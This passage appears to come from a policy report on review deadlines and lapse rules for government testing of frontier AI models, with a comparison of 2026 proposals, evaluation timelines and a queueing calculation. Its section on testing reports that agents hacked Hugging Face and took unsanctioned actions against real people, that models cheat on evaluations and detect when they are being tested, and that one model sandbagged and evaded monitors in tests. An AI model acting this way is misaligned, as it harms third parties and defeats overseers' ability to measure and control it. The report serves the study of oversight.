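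For AI models, the choice between deemed approval and permission to proceed would matter most when testers find a danger after the deadline, such as on day 35 of a 30-day review. If the missed deadline had only allowed the developer to proceed, the reviewer could object at once, provided the statute preserved that power. If it had counted as approval, the reviewer might first have to revoke that approval, after any notice and hearing the law required. Deemed approval would also let the developer advertise its model as approved even though the testers had not finished.

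### What starts, stops and restarts the clock

The length of a review depends as much on the rules for counting days as on the number in the statute. The 45 days for reviewing an SRO's proposal run from publication, not filing, so the SEC could delay the start by publishing late. Congress limited this delay in the U.S. Code. Once an SRO has posted its proposal on a public website, the SEC has 15 days to send the notice to the Federal Register, and if it misses that deadline, the 45 days run from the date of the posting. For masts, the FCC's 2014 order required a decision within 60 days but did not define when a request counted as submitted, and the FCC had to return to the question in 2020 (Federal Register, 2020).

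Many clocks also depend on whether the application is complete, so a reviewer who needs more time may be tempted to keep finding something missing. The FCC rule restricts this practice. A local government can pause the 60-day clock only if, within 30 days of receiving the request, it gives the applicant a written list of everything that is missing. The clock resumes when the applicant supplies the missing items. The local government then has 10 days to say that something on the list is still missing, and it may not add new items. A moratorium on applications does not stop the clock.

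If a reviewer misses the deadline for checking whether an application is complete, the rules may treat it as complete. For example, a company that wants to attach equipment to a utility's poles applies to the utility, which is usually a private business. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the utility has 10 business days to say whether the application is complete. If it doesn't respond in that time, or rejects the application as incomplete without giving reasons, the application counts as complete and the survey of the poles can follow.

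Requests for information can delay a merger far longer than the initial 30 days. If either agency issues a "second request" during that period, the companies usually have to wait until 30 days after they have substantially complied with it, and collecting the documents can take months. To reduce the risk of a second request, a buyer will sometimes withdraw its notification and file again within two business days, which gives the agencies another 30 days to review the deal.

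Applicants can also agree to an extension. An SRO can give the SEC more time, an applicant to FINRA can accept a later date in writing, and a mast owner and a local government can agree to pause the review period. These agreements are useful when both sides want to finish a test properly. They are less voluntary if the applicant expects the reviewer to refuse otherwise, or will need that reviewer's approval again, as an AI developer would for every new model.

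An applicant may still have to wait after a reviewer meets its deadline. SEC staff approved the crypto fund described above on 22 July 2025, but a stay stopped the approval from taking effect. The commissioners replaced it with their own approval in November, according to their order in the Federal Register. The exchange could not rely on the statutory deadline during those four months, because the SEC had already issued an order.

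Under the FDA's rules for clinical trials, these mechanisms can add up. Suppose a company submits its plan on 1 March, and the FDA telephones to order a hold on 31 March, the last day allowed. The letter giving the reasons arrives on 30 April, also the last day allowed. The company answers on 30 May. On 13 June the FDA tells it that the answer omitted one point. The FDA's 30-day period for a reply starts only once it has a complete response, so the period has not yet begun. The company supplies the missing data on 20 June, and the FDA lifts the hold on 20 July.

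The trial can now start, 141 days after the company applied. The FDA met every deadline, and none was longer than 30 days. The FDA took 104 of the 141 days and the company took 37. If the company had sent an amendment on 10 July, the FDA could have reviewed it in the time remaining or started a new 30-day clock, which would have moved the deadline to 9 August.

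## What do the AI testing proposals say about time limits?

By early December 2026, two of the main federal proposals for testing AI models had a lapse rule. OpenAI's June blueprint and a November House bill would both let a developer release a model if the government agency reviewing it had not finished in time, but the model would not be deemed approved. Among the proposals for a body like FINRA, only Hassabis's sets a maximum review time, and he does not explain what would happen if the body missed it.

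### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

None of the federal proposals had become law. The White House was still reviewing the Treasury's plan for a FINRA-like regulator in July, when Claims Journal ran Bloomberg's story on it. In September Trump signed an accord on AI with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. It is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord leaves room for later regulation, though Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

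The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would license private reviewers under federal supervision without creating an SRO. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed it on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A month later, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take the bill up in September. It also reported that he wanted to add language on containing AI systems, because in July OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

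By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill. She might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes, according to a Politico story summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The changes the roundup lists would leave stricter state laws in force, widen incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help to build new models, but they do not include a deadline for reviewing a model.

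Any bill that this Congress has not passed will die when its term ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. AP still expects passage to be difficult, because Congress legislates slowly and Trump dislikes anything that could hinder the industry. A law that eventually passes may therefore contain different deadline clauses from those proposed in 2026.

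### OpenAI's blueprint: a compulsory test without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is dated 2 June, the day Trump signed the executive order on voluntary testing. OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it and let it hire quickly at competitive salaries. Once CAISI had the expertise and capacity, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for evaluation before public release. CAISI would assess what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains in the product as deployed. A later version would need a new evaluation only if it crossed thresholds set in advance.

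CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. Much of the pressure on developers would come from this publicity. For example, a company that released a model after CAISI had found that it could help someone make a biological weapon would have to defend that decision publicly.

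Under OpenAI's blueprint, Congress would set a time limit for each evaluation, but the blueprint does not give a number of days. If CAISI ran out of time because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model "without penalty". The phrase "other constraints" could cover a delay that the developer had caused. For example, if the limit were 30 days and the developer gave CAISI the version with safeguards only on day 20, CAISI would probably miss the deadline and the developer could release the model. The FCC's mast rule deals with a similar problem by pausing the clock while an application is incomplete, but OpenAI's blueprint has no rule on what starts or stops the clock.

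The rule is permission to proceed because CAISI would never approve a model, even one that did well on every test. Its silence cannot stand in for a decision that it has no power to make. Two other parts of the blueprint support this reading:

- OpenAI wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. If CAISI was late, the public could buy the model while government staff could not use it, unless another recognised evaluator had tested it.
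- OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors" from liability for severe harms. A person whom the model had harmed could still sue the developer, and the missed deadline would not be a complete defence.

A rule that blocked a release whenever CAISI missed its deadline would fit badly with the rest of the blueprint, which would not let CAISI stop a release even by showing that the model was dangerous. Under such a rule, an understaffed CAISI could also hold up every frontier model in the country, even if it found no fault with any of them.

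The main objection comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. In a commentary with the same title as the blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) argues that the requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI’s capacity". If CAISI could test two models in the time allowed and developers submitted four, two could be released untested, even though evaluation would still be legally compulsory. Congress could also weaken the requirement without amending it, by cutting CAISI's budget.

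OpenAI has a partial answer, since the obligation would begin only when CAISI was ready. But an agency that was ready in the first year could fall behind in the third if developers released models more often or the tests grew longer. Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control over an AI system or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. The blueprint names both as risks, so Congress would be setting a time limit before anyone had designed the tests for them or knew how long those tests would take.

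OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks once the federal framework is in place. Khan warns that Congress could enact the override years before CAISI has working methods. The overlapping requirements in California's SB 53, which is already in force, would stop applying before CAISI could complete a federal evaluation.

OpenAI accepts that tests before release leave gaps, so it also proposes that private assessors certified by CAISI periodically examine the leading developers, including the models they use only internally. These assessments would not depend on a release date, so a missed deadline would not cancel them. Khan doubts that building a new private industry of assessors is the best route, because with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. The same argument applies to an industry-funded SRO,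 which would also have to be built from scratch.

### The American AI Security Act: a veto that expires

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in the House on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes its main terms. The Commerce Department would write the regulations with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other officials. Before first releasing a covered model or deploying a substantially modified version, a developer would have to give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

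Each review under the bill would last 30 days and could be extended once by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. If the clock started on submission, a review of a model submitted on 1 March would be due by 31 March, or by 30 April if extended. If the government has not finished by then, the bill lets the developer deploy the model. This too is permission to proceed, because it removes a barrier to release without any finding about the model.

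The deadline matters more here than in OpenAI's blueprint, because the developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. If the NSA concludes on 29 April that the model needs stronger safeguards, the developer has to add them before release. If the NSA reaches the same conclusion on 2 May, the model may already be on sale without them. MeriTalk does not report whether a late recommendation would bind the developer.

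An NSA reviewer who had not finished the biology tests by day 55 would therefore have a strong reason to send recommendations based on partial results. FDA reviewers in the same position can put a clinical trial on hold when they cannot confirm that it is reasonably safe. The NSA could do something similar only if the law allowed it to recommend that the developer wait. A broad power to do so could make the deadline almost meaningless for developers, while a narrow one would leave the public relying on the NSA to finish its tests in time.

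Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. A body like FINRA would have to solve both problems. The body Hassabis proposes would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security tests, so whether it met its deadline would depend partly on government testers it did not employ.

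### Proposals that would require a pass

Hassabis's 30-day period applies to the first, voluntary stage of his plan. That stage would not need a rule for what happens when the period ends, because a developer could release its model regardless of what the body did. He does not say whether the period would still apply once developers had to pass the tests. If it did, a model with unfinished tests on day 30 would not have passed, so the developer would have to keep waiting unless the law provided otherwise.

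He would also update the tests regularly, perhaps every quarter at first, and replace those that had become too easy. A 30-day review would overlap with a quarterly update about one time in three. The body would then need a rule on whether a model already under review had to take the new tests, and whether the 30 days started again. Without such a rule, a developer could lose most of a month for reasons unrelated to its model. Developers would also have to work with the body on critical vulnerabilities that appeared after release, so the body would help deal with dangers it had missed.

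Under Thomas's proposal, a model would have to pass testing even before internal use, so a delay would affect the developer earlier than under Hassabis's plan, because its own engineers could not start using the model. The time limit Thomas mentions is a minimum testing period, which would not limit how long a developer waits in a queue.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, would go further than any of these proposals. She has published a framework for a National AI Charter Act but has not introduced a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). An AI company worth at least $1 billion would need Congress to approve its right to operate, and smaller companies would need a charter from a new federal authority. Charters would come up for renewal every ten years. High-risk systems would have to be shown to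 be safe in isolated government facilities and receive federal approval before release. The article gives no time limit for that approval, and the framework does not yet define an "AI company".

The Treasury's plan may or may not belong in this group. Its reported outline includes neither a review period nor a lapse rule.

### Audits on a schedule of their own

Some proposals avoid late reviews by separating the review from the release. Google's FARO would rely on annual audits and on attestation, in which someone formally vouches that a developer has met the rules. It has no review period for individual models, so it has no deadline of the kind that CAISI or the NSA might miss. However, auditors may see a model long after the public does. A model released the week after an audit might not be audited for almost a year.

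The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses shorter intervals and gives its reviewers more independence from the industry. Under its July text, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license "independent verification organizations". Only a "very large" frontier developer would have to hire one, meaning a company that had revenue of more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safety framework, governance and risk controls were adequate, including for models the developer used only internally.

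The verifier would decide how often to report, but at least every six months. The developer must separately publish a report on a new model before or when deploying it, including the results of its own assessments of catastrophic risk and an account of any help from third parties. These reporting rules do not require the developer to wait for the verifier before releasing the model. If a verifier reported on 1 January and 1 July, and the developer released a model on 15 January, the next scheduled report would arrive 167 days after the release.

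Each verifier report must describe anything that limited the verifier's ability to assess the developer thoroughly, which would include too little time or access. The report must go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risks. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. This gives the verifier a reason to record its doubts instead of approving unfinished work.

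Verifiers' capacity also affects timing under the FRONTIER Act, though at a different point than in OpenAI's blueprint. A very large developer would have up to a year to hire a verifier, starting on the day the Under Secretary first licensed one with capacity for a client. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, those rules would be due by 28 August 2027. Even if the Under Secretary licensed the first such verifier that day, developers could wait until 28 August 2028 to hire one. If no verifier with capacity were ever licensed, the obligation to hire one would never begin.

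Anthropic's June framework treats a lack of sufficient time for the evaluator as a violation in itself, so a developer could not gain by stalling. OpenAI's rule is nearly the opposite, since it lets the developer release the model when the evaluator has run out of time. The weakness of Anthropic's approach is that "sufficient" is a matter of judgement. A developer and its evaluator could easily disagree about it a week before a launch, and somebody would have to settle the dispute quickly.

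Khan describes the framework as a regime in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. According to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the rules would apply only to developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Anthropic has since turned the framework's ideas into a draft bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Under the draft, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each covered developer and its models. The evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill.

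Blocking a model would be difficult under this draft. Only the Commerce Department could seek a block, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Under a rule like this, government delay already favours the developer because the model can stay on the market until a judge rules, so a formal lapse rule would add little.

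California's SB 813, as state senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let developers seek certification from private bodies designated by the state, in return for some protection in lawsuits. Developers could have released a model without the certificate, so a slow certifier would have left the developer without that protection but would not have delayed the launch.

### Voluntary access

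The June executive order is the only one of these federal texts that both mentions a review period and has taken effect. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes government access for up to 30 days before "broader release", while MeriTalk, which follows the order more closely, describes access for up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners. On that reading, the 30 days could end well before the public gets the model, because trusted partners may get it first.

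The difference for the developer is mostly practical, since a company that stopped waiting on day 10 could release its model without breaking the order. It might still hesitate, because the June export controls showed that the government had other ways to block a release. The administration did not disclose how its August process works, so any lapse rule in it is not public.

AP mentions auditors but no review period in its description of the September accord. The accord could lead companies to accept more outside scrutiny, but a company that ignored an auditor's warning would break its commitment without breaking the law. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight becomes harder as models become more powerful. If she is right, a time limit that allows plenty of time to review today's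 models may be too short for later ones.

### The federal proposals compared

Where the table has "not stated" or "not reported", Congress or the new body would still have to write the rule.

| Proposal | Reviewer | What the developer must do | Time allowed for one model | Can a bad result block release? | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Federal agencies | Nothing; access is voluntary | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access | No | Not stated; the developer may release anyway |
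| August process under the order | Federal agencies | Nothing; access is voluntary | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Undergo an evaluation before public release, once CAISI has the capacity | A statutory limit; length not stated | No | The developer may release without penalty |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Give access before release | 30 days, plus one extension of 30 | Generally yes, until the developer carries out the recommendations | The developer may release |
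| Hassabis's standards body | Industry-funded body under federal oversight | Share models voluntarily at first; later pass its tests | Up to 30 days in the voluntary stage; later not stated | Not at first; later yes | Not stated |
| Thomas's SRO | Industry-funded SRO | Join, and pass tests before any deployment | Possibly a minimum; maximum not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| Google's FARO | Body modelled on FINRA | Attestation and annual audits | No period for one model | No review tied to one model | No deadline to miss |
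| Treasury plan | Independent regulator reporting to the SEC | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Licensed private verifiers | Publish a report by release; the largest developers must also hire a verifier | Verifier reports at least every 6 months | Reporting rules require publication, not a pass | Reporting rules do not make release wait |
| Anthropic's framework and draft bill | Outside evaluators | Test models and undergo regular outside review | Sufficient time for the evaluator | Under the draft bill, only by order of a federal judge | Under the framework, too little time is a violation |
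| Jayapal's charter framework | Government testing facilities | Obtain a charter, and approval for high-risk systems | Not reported | Yes | Not reported |
| September accord | Internal and external auditors | Nothing binding | Not reported | No | Not reported |

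## How long does testing a frontier model take, and when would a queue form?

CAISI finished testing one recent Chinese model about three weeks after its release. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for four weeks before its release. These are elapsed times, and testers rarely publish how many days of work a review took. A queue forms if models arrive faster than the reviewer can test them. This can happen even when the reviewer has enough staff for the year as a whole, because developers do not space their releases evenly.

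### From access to retesting

An outside evaluator first needs access to the model. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, points out that a company now grants access at its own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, apparently with its safeguards removed (METR, 2026). It also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before it answers.

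Testers need a version of the model without safeguards because they learn little from a refusal about what the model could do if someone got past it. CAISI often gets such versions, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*.

Next, the testers set the model up on their own systems. An AI agent works through a harness, the software that lets it run commands, use tools and keep notes. A poorly fitted harness can make a strong model look weak, and OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its coding harness. The testers must also stop the agent from reaching anything outside the test environment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's counterpart, disclosed that during a routine cyber test its agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI has since changed its security and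 says some of that work is unfinished.

Classified tests need still more preparation. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow for testing in classified environments. But Khan argued a month later that the government lacked usable arrangements for the clearances and data-sharing that such tests require. A reviewer that has to arrange clearances after a model arrives could lose weeks.

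Automated tests are usually the quickest part. In the simplest kind, a program asks the model hundreds of questions and scores the answers. Tests of agents take longer because the model has to work through each task step by step. If one attempt at a hacking task took eight hours and the testers could run 50 at once, 300 attempts would take two days. CAISI has a team that builds systems for fast, large-scale testing, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*.

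Testers can shorten these runs by limiting how much computing the agent may use on each attempt, but the limit affects the result. AISI found that raising the limit changed both the models' measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. A reviewer in a hurry may therefore report that a model cannot do a task it could have done with a higher limit.

Human experts look for what a fixed set of tasks would miss. A specialist can notice that a failed attack was nearly right, give the model a hint and see how far it then gets. CAISI's cyber team runs some of its tests automatically and some with human help. Expert testing is hard to speed up by buying more computers, and few people can do it.

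Some questions need a trial with many people. A model may answer written questions about viruses correctly but be little help to a beginner in a laboratory. To measure the practical effect, researchers ran a randomised trial from June to August 2025 in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on biology tasks, some with AI models and others with only the internet. Designing the trial, recruiting participants and analysing the results took additional time. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, so the models in the trial were already an older generation when it ended.

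A reviewer could not repeat a trial like this for every model, because the laboratory work alone would take most or all of a 60-day review, the longest that the American AI Security Act would allow. The reviewer would have to use written questions and shorter exercises to estimate how much a model would help somebody in a laboratory. A longer review period could improve that estimate but would not replace the trial.

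Tests of safeguards come next, or run alongside the others if the developer has supplied both versions of the model. Testers look for jailbreaks, and much of the search can be automated. AISI has published a technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. How long the search takes depends largely on computing power. OpenAI used 700,000 processor-hours to attack GPT-5.6, which is about 29 days on 1,000 processors or three days on 10,000. A reviewer with a small budget might therefore need a month for a search that a developer can finish in three days.

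The testers then have to work out what the results mean. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only whether the agent booked the right flight would miss a serious mistake made along the way. To catch such mistakes, a person or another program has to read the record of each step, which can be very long even for a single run.

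This reading is essential because models can cheat, which means getting a high score in a way the test's designers did not intend, for example by finding the answer key. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, so a reviewer who had only the automatic scores on day 29 would not yet have a reliable result.

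The last stage is retesting. If the testers find a jailbreak and the developer fixes it, the model on sale will differ from the one they tested. The fix may fail against a slightly different attack or make the model refuse harmless requests. OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5 and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed the fix. AISI could not verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to take OpenAI's word that the fix worked. A fix that arrives on day 25 of a 30-day review leaves five days to repeat the relevant tests.

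### How long reviews have taken

CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has unusually clear dates. Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July, and published the results on 17 July. CAISI did not need Z.ai's permission, since anyone could download the model, and it had no fixes to retest. The 21-page assessment covered capabilities, safeguards and security.

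METR's four weeks with GPT-5 covered a narrower set of questions, namely whether the model could carry out three kinds of dangerous activity on its own. METR mainly used its time-horizon test, which estimates the longest tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. It did not assess misuse, biological or chemical weapons, or whether the model's aims match its developer's (alignment). A reviewer responsible for all these risks would need either more time or several teams working at once.

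Developers' own tests can be much shorter. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, an online compilation, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI gave testers a few days for work that had once taken weeks or months. The compilation lists testing times of more than six months for GPT-4 and under a week for o3, a 2025 model, but it is a secondary source and the two figures may not cover the same work.

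OpenAI seems to have spent longer testing GPT-5.6. At the model's general release, OpenAI described the preceding tests as its most extensive evaluation period yet, but did not say how long they took in total.

| Model or study | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Under a week, as reported | Safety testing before release |
| GLM-5.3 | Two weeks, as planned | Z.ai's delay before releasing the weights |
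| GPT-5.6 | Roughly two weeks | The limited preview, after earlier testing |
| GLM-5.2 | 22 days | From release to the end of CAISI's assessment |
| GPT-5 | Four weeks | METR's access before release |
| Biology trial | June to August 2025 | The trial with 153 people |

Thirty days is therefore long enough for a serious evaluation if the reviewer can start at once. These cases are weaker evidence that it is long enough for a full review, because METR left out whole categories of risk and CAISI did not have to wait for Z.ai to fix anything. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) supports developers voluntarily sharing models with new capabilities a few weeks before release, but he opposes compulsory review because he expects it to become a bottleneck. A few weeks would fit the times in the table, but only if CAISI had testers free when the model arrived.

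### What extra runs can establish

More time lets testers repeat a test, which matters most for rare failures. If a model has the same chance p of giving dangerous help on each attempt at a certain kind of request, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it gives none in n attempts is (1 − p)^n.

If the failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 attempts would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent. Testers who do see none can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

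In the example of the eight-hour hacking task, 300 attempts took two days. With the same equipment, 3,000 would take 20 days, or two-thirds of a 30-day review, for one type of task alone. The testers could cut the time by running more attempts at once if they could pay for the computing. A single failure in 300 attempts would raise the 95 per cent limit from about 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

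Whether a failure rate of 0.1 per cent is low enough depends on the harm and on how often people try. A million attempts would produce about 1,000 failures, which might be tolerable if they were rude answers but would be alarming if they were usable instructions for a weapon.

Testers do not need the same number of runs for every question. AISI has released a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. If a model fails 100 times in its first 200 attempts, testers do not need another 2,800 attempts to know that its safeguard is weak. Stopping early saves fewer runs when a model looks safe, because it takes many runs to prove that a failure is rare.

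The calculated limit applies only to the kinds of attack that the testers sampled. Repeating one request 3,000 times tests only one attack, while a real attacker will look for wording that works. A longer review therefore helps most if the testers use part of it to try new kinds of attack.

### Problems that more time does not solve

The calculation above assumes that the model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and 3,000 clean runs would then put a limit only on its failure rate when it knows it is being tested. OpenAI clarified this point in September when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and readers have to weigh it against evidence that the model can tell when it is being evaluated.

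A model may also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. In tests that pushed Astra to evade its monitors, OpenAI found that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. The result does not show that Astra does this unprompted, but it makes a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than it used to be. AISI has compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging, and a better method would help a reviewer more than another month of the same tests.

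Tests can also be too easy. If a model solves every task in a set, testers learn only that it is at least that capable. They need harder tasks to find its limit, because repeating the same ones won't reveal it. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step cyberattacks, and each success makes the simulation less useful for telling strong models apart. Nguyen and colleagues list this among several weaknesses in how frontier models are measured. They also object that evaluators leave out the uncertainty in their results, and that a certificate from one date means little for a system that keeps changing.

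A reviewer usually cannot build a new test while reviewing a model, because that involves designing the tasks and checking that a skilled person can do them and that the scoring is sound. This work has to happen between reviews and needs the same staff. If a body spends all its time meeting deadlines, its tests will gradually become outdated as models improve.

Some risks have no test yet. AP reports that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom were senior AI officials at the National Security Agency and NIST, say that no public or private institution has done frontier evaluation at scale. They propose that a new standards body describe its early results as provisional.

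### CAISI's budget, staff and workload

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million by including half of a $10 million federal technology loan spread over two years. IFP, a think tank, also uses the higher figure and considers it too small for CAISI's tasks. If Thomas is right that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year, the $10 million would pay for ten of them and leave nothing for computing.

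AP reports that Britain's AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget, while Transformer says it has almost six times CAISI's funding. The two estimates are close after allowing for the loan, and both imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. AISI also has more than three times as many staff.

CAISI has six teams, which NIST describes as small. They work on agent security, real-world measurement, chemistry and biology, cyber, general assessment of frontier models, and partnerships. None was hiring at the end of September. By then the administration had renamed the unit the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It has had no permanent director since Fall resigned. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior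 officials to the White House. The move might give the centre more influence, as some people told AP, but it could also take experienced people away from testing.

By 5 May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. That is about 27 a year, counting from the joint British and American test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet published in November 2024. But the total includes tests done after release and counts a brief check the same as a full assessment, so we can't conclude from it that CAISI could carry out 27 compulsory reviews a year, each covering every serious risk.

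The quality of this work is hard to judge from outside. In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put Trump's executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. NIST has since published assessments of GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and, jointly with AISI, Kimi K3, so AP's November statement that the centre had stopped publishing its research is too strong. All three models are Chinese, so the assessments reveal little about how long CAISI spends testing American models before release.

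Transformer notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This may reflect AISI's greater resources. CAISI may also have reported weaknesses privately, especially if they involved national security.

No queue has been documented at CAISI, which is unsurprising because its testing is voluntary. If the centre is too busy, it can test fewer models or test them less thoroughly, and no developer has to wait. If review were compulsory, the same shortage would cause delays. David Sacks, then a White House AI adviser, warned of such delays when he said that overzealous testing could slow deployment, whichever agency ran it.

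Congress could fund more testing capacity. A House bill to establish CAISI in law would give it $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger centre that would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. More funding would not fill the posts immediately. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the people who can do this work can easily earn more in the private sector.

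### How many models would arrive?

The number of reviews would depend on what the law counts as a new model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, GPT-5.6 in June and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 69 days after the preview of GPT-5.6 began. GPT-5.6 was a family of three models, and OpenAI treated all three as highly capable in cybersecurity and biology. A reviewer could test the family once or test each model separately, which would take much more work.

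If each of the roughly five frontier developers released a covered model every two months, there would be 30 reviews a year. Reviewing substantially modified versions as well could add many more. Raising the threshold for review or exempting small updates would reduce the number.

Releases also come in bunches. Fable 5, GLM-5.2 and the preview of GPT-5.6 all came out within three weeks in June 2026. Competing companies have reasons to launch at about the same time. A reviewer with enough staff for an average month might have had too few in June.

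### A worked example of a queue

The following numbers are invented. Forty models a year arrive at a reviewer at random times. A review occupies one team for 30 days on average, but some reviews are much shorter and others much longer. Any team can review any model, and free teams take models in order of arrival.

The reviews need 40 × 30 = 1,200 team-days a year. Three teams can supply only 1,095, so the backlog would grow every year. Four teams can supply 1,460, which covers the yearly total, but some models would still have to wait when several arrive together, because a team that is idle in March cannot save its time for June.

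The Erlang C formula, which the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out for telephone exchanges, gives the size of the wait. Let c be the number of teams and a the average number of teams that the work would keep busy. Here a = 1,200 ÷ 365, or about 3.29. The chance C that an arriving model finds every team busy is

C = B ÷ (A + B)

where A = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)!

and B = (a^c/c!) × c/(c − a).

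The average wait is C × 30 ÷ (c − a) days. The chance of waiting more than t days is C × e^(−(c − a)t/30).

For four teams, A is 15.6 and B is 27.3, so C is about 0.64. Nearly two models in three would have to wait, and the average wait over all models would be 0.64 × 30 ÷ 0.71, or about 27 days, which is almost as long as the average review. About 31 per cent of models would wait more than 30 days. Under a 60-day limit that runs from submission, reviewers would have less time left for those models than an average review takes.

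A fifth team cuts the average wait to about 5.5 days and the chance of waiting more than 30 days to about 6 per cent. The last column of the table shows how many reviews would still be unfinished on day 60, counting both the wait and the review.

| Teams | Share of time busy | Models that have to wait | Average wait | Waiting over 30 days | Unfinished on day 60 |
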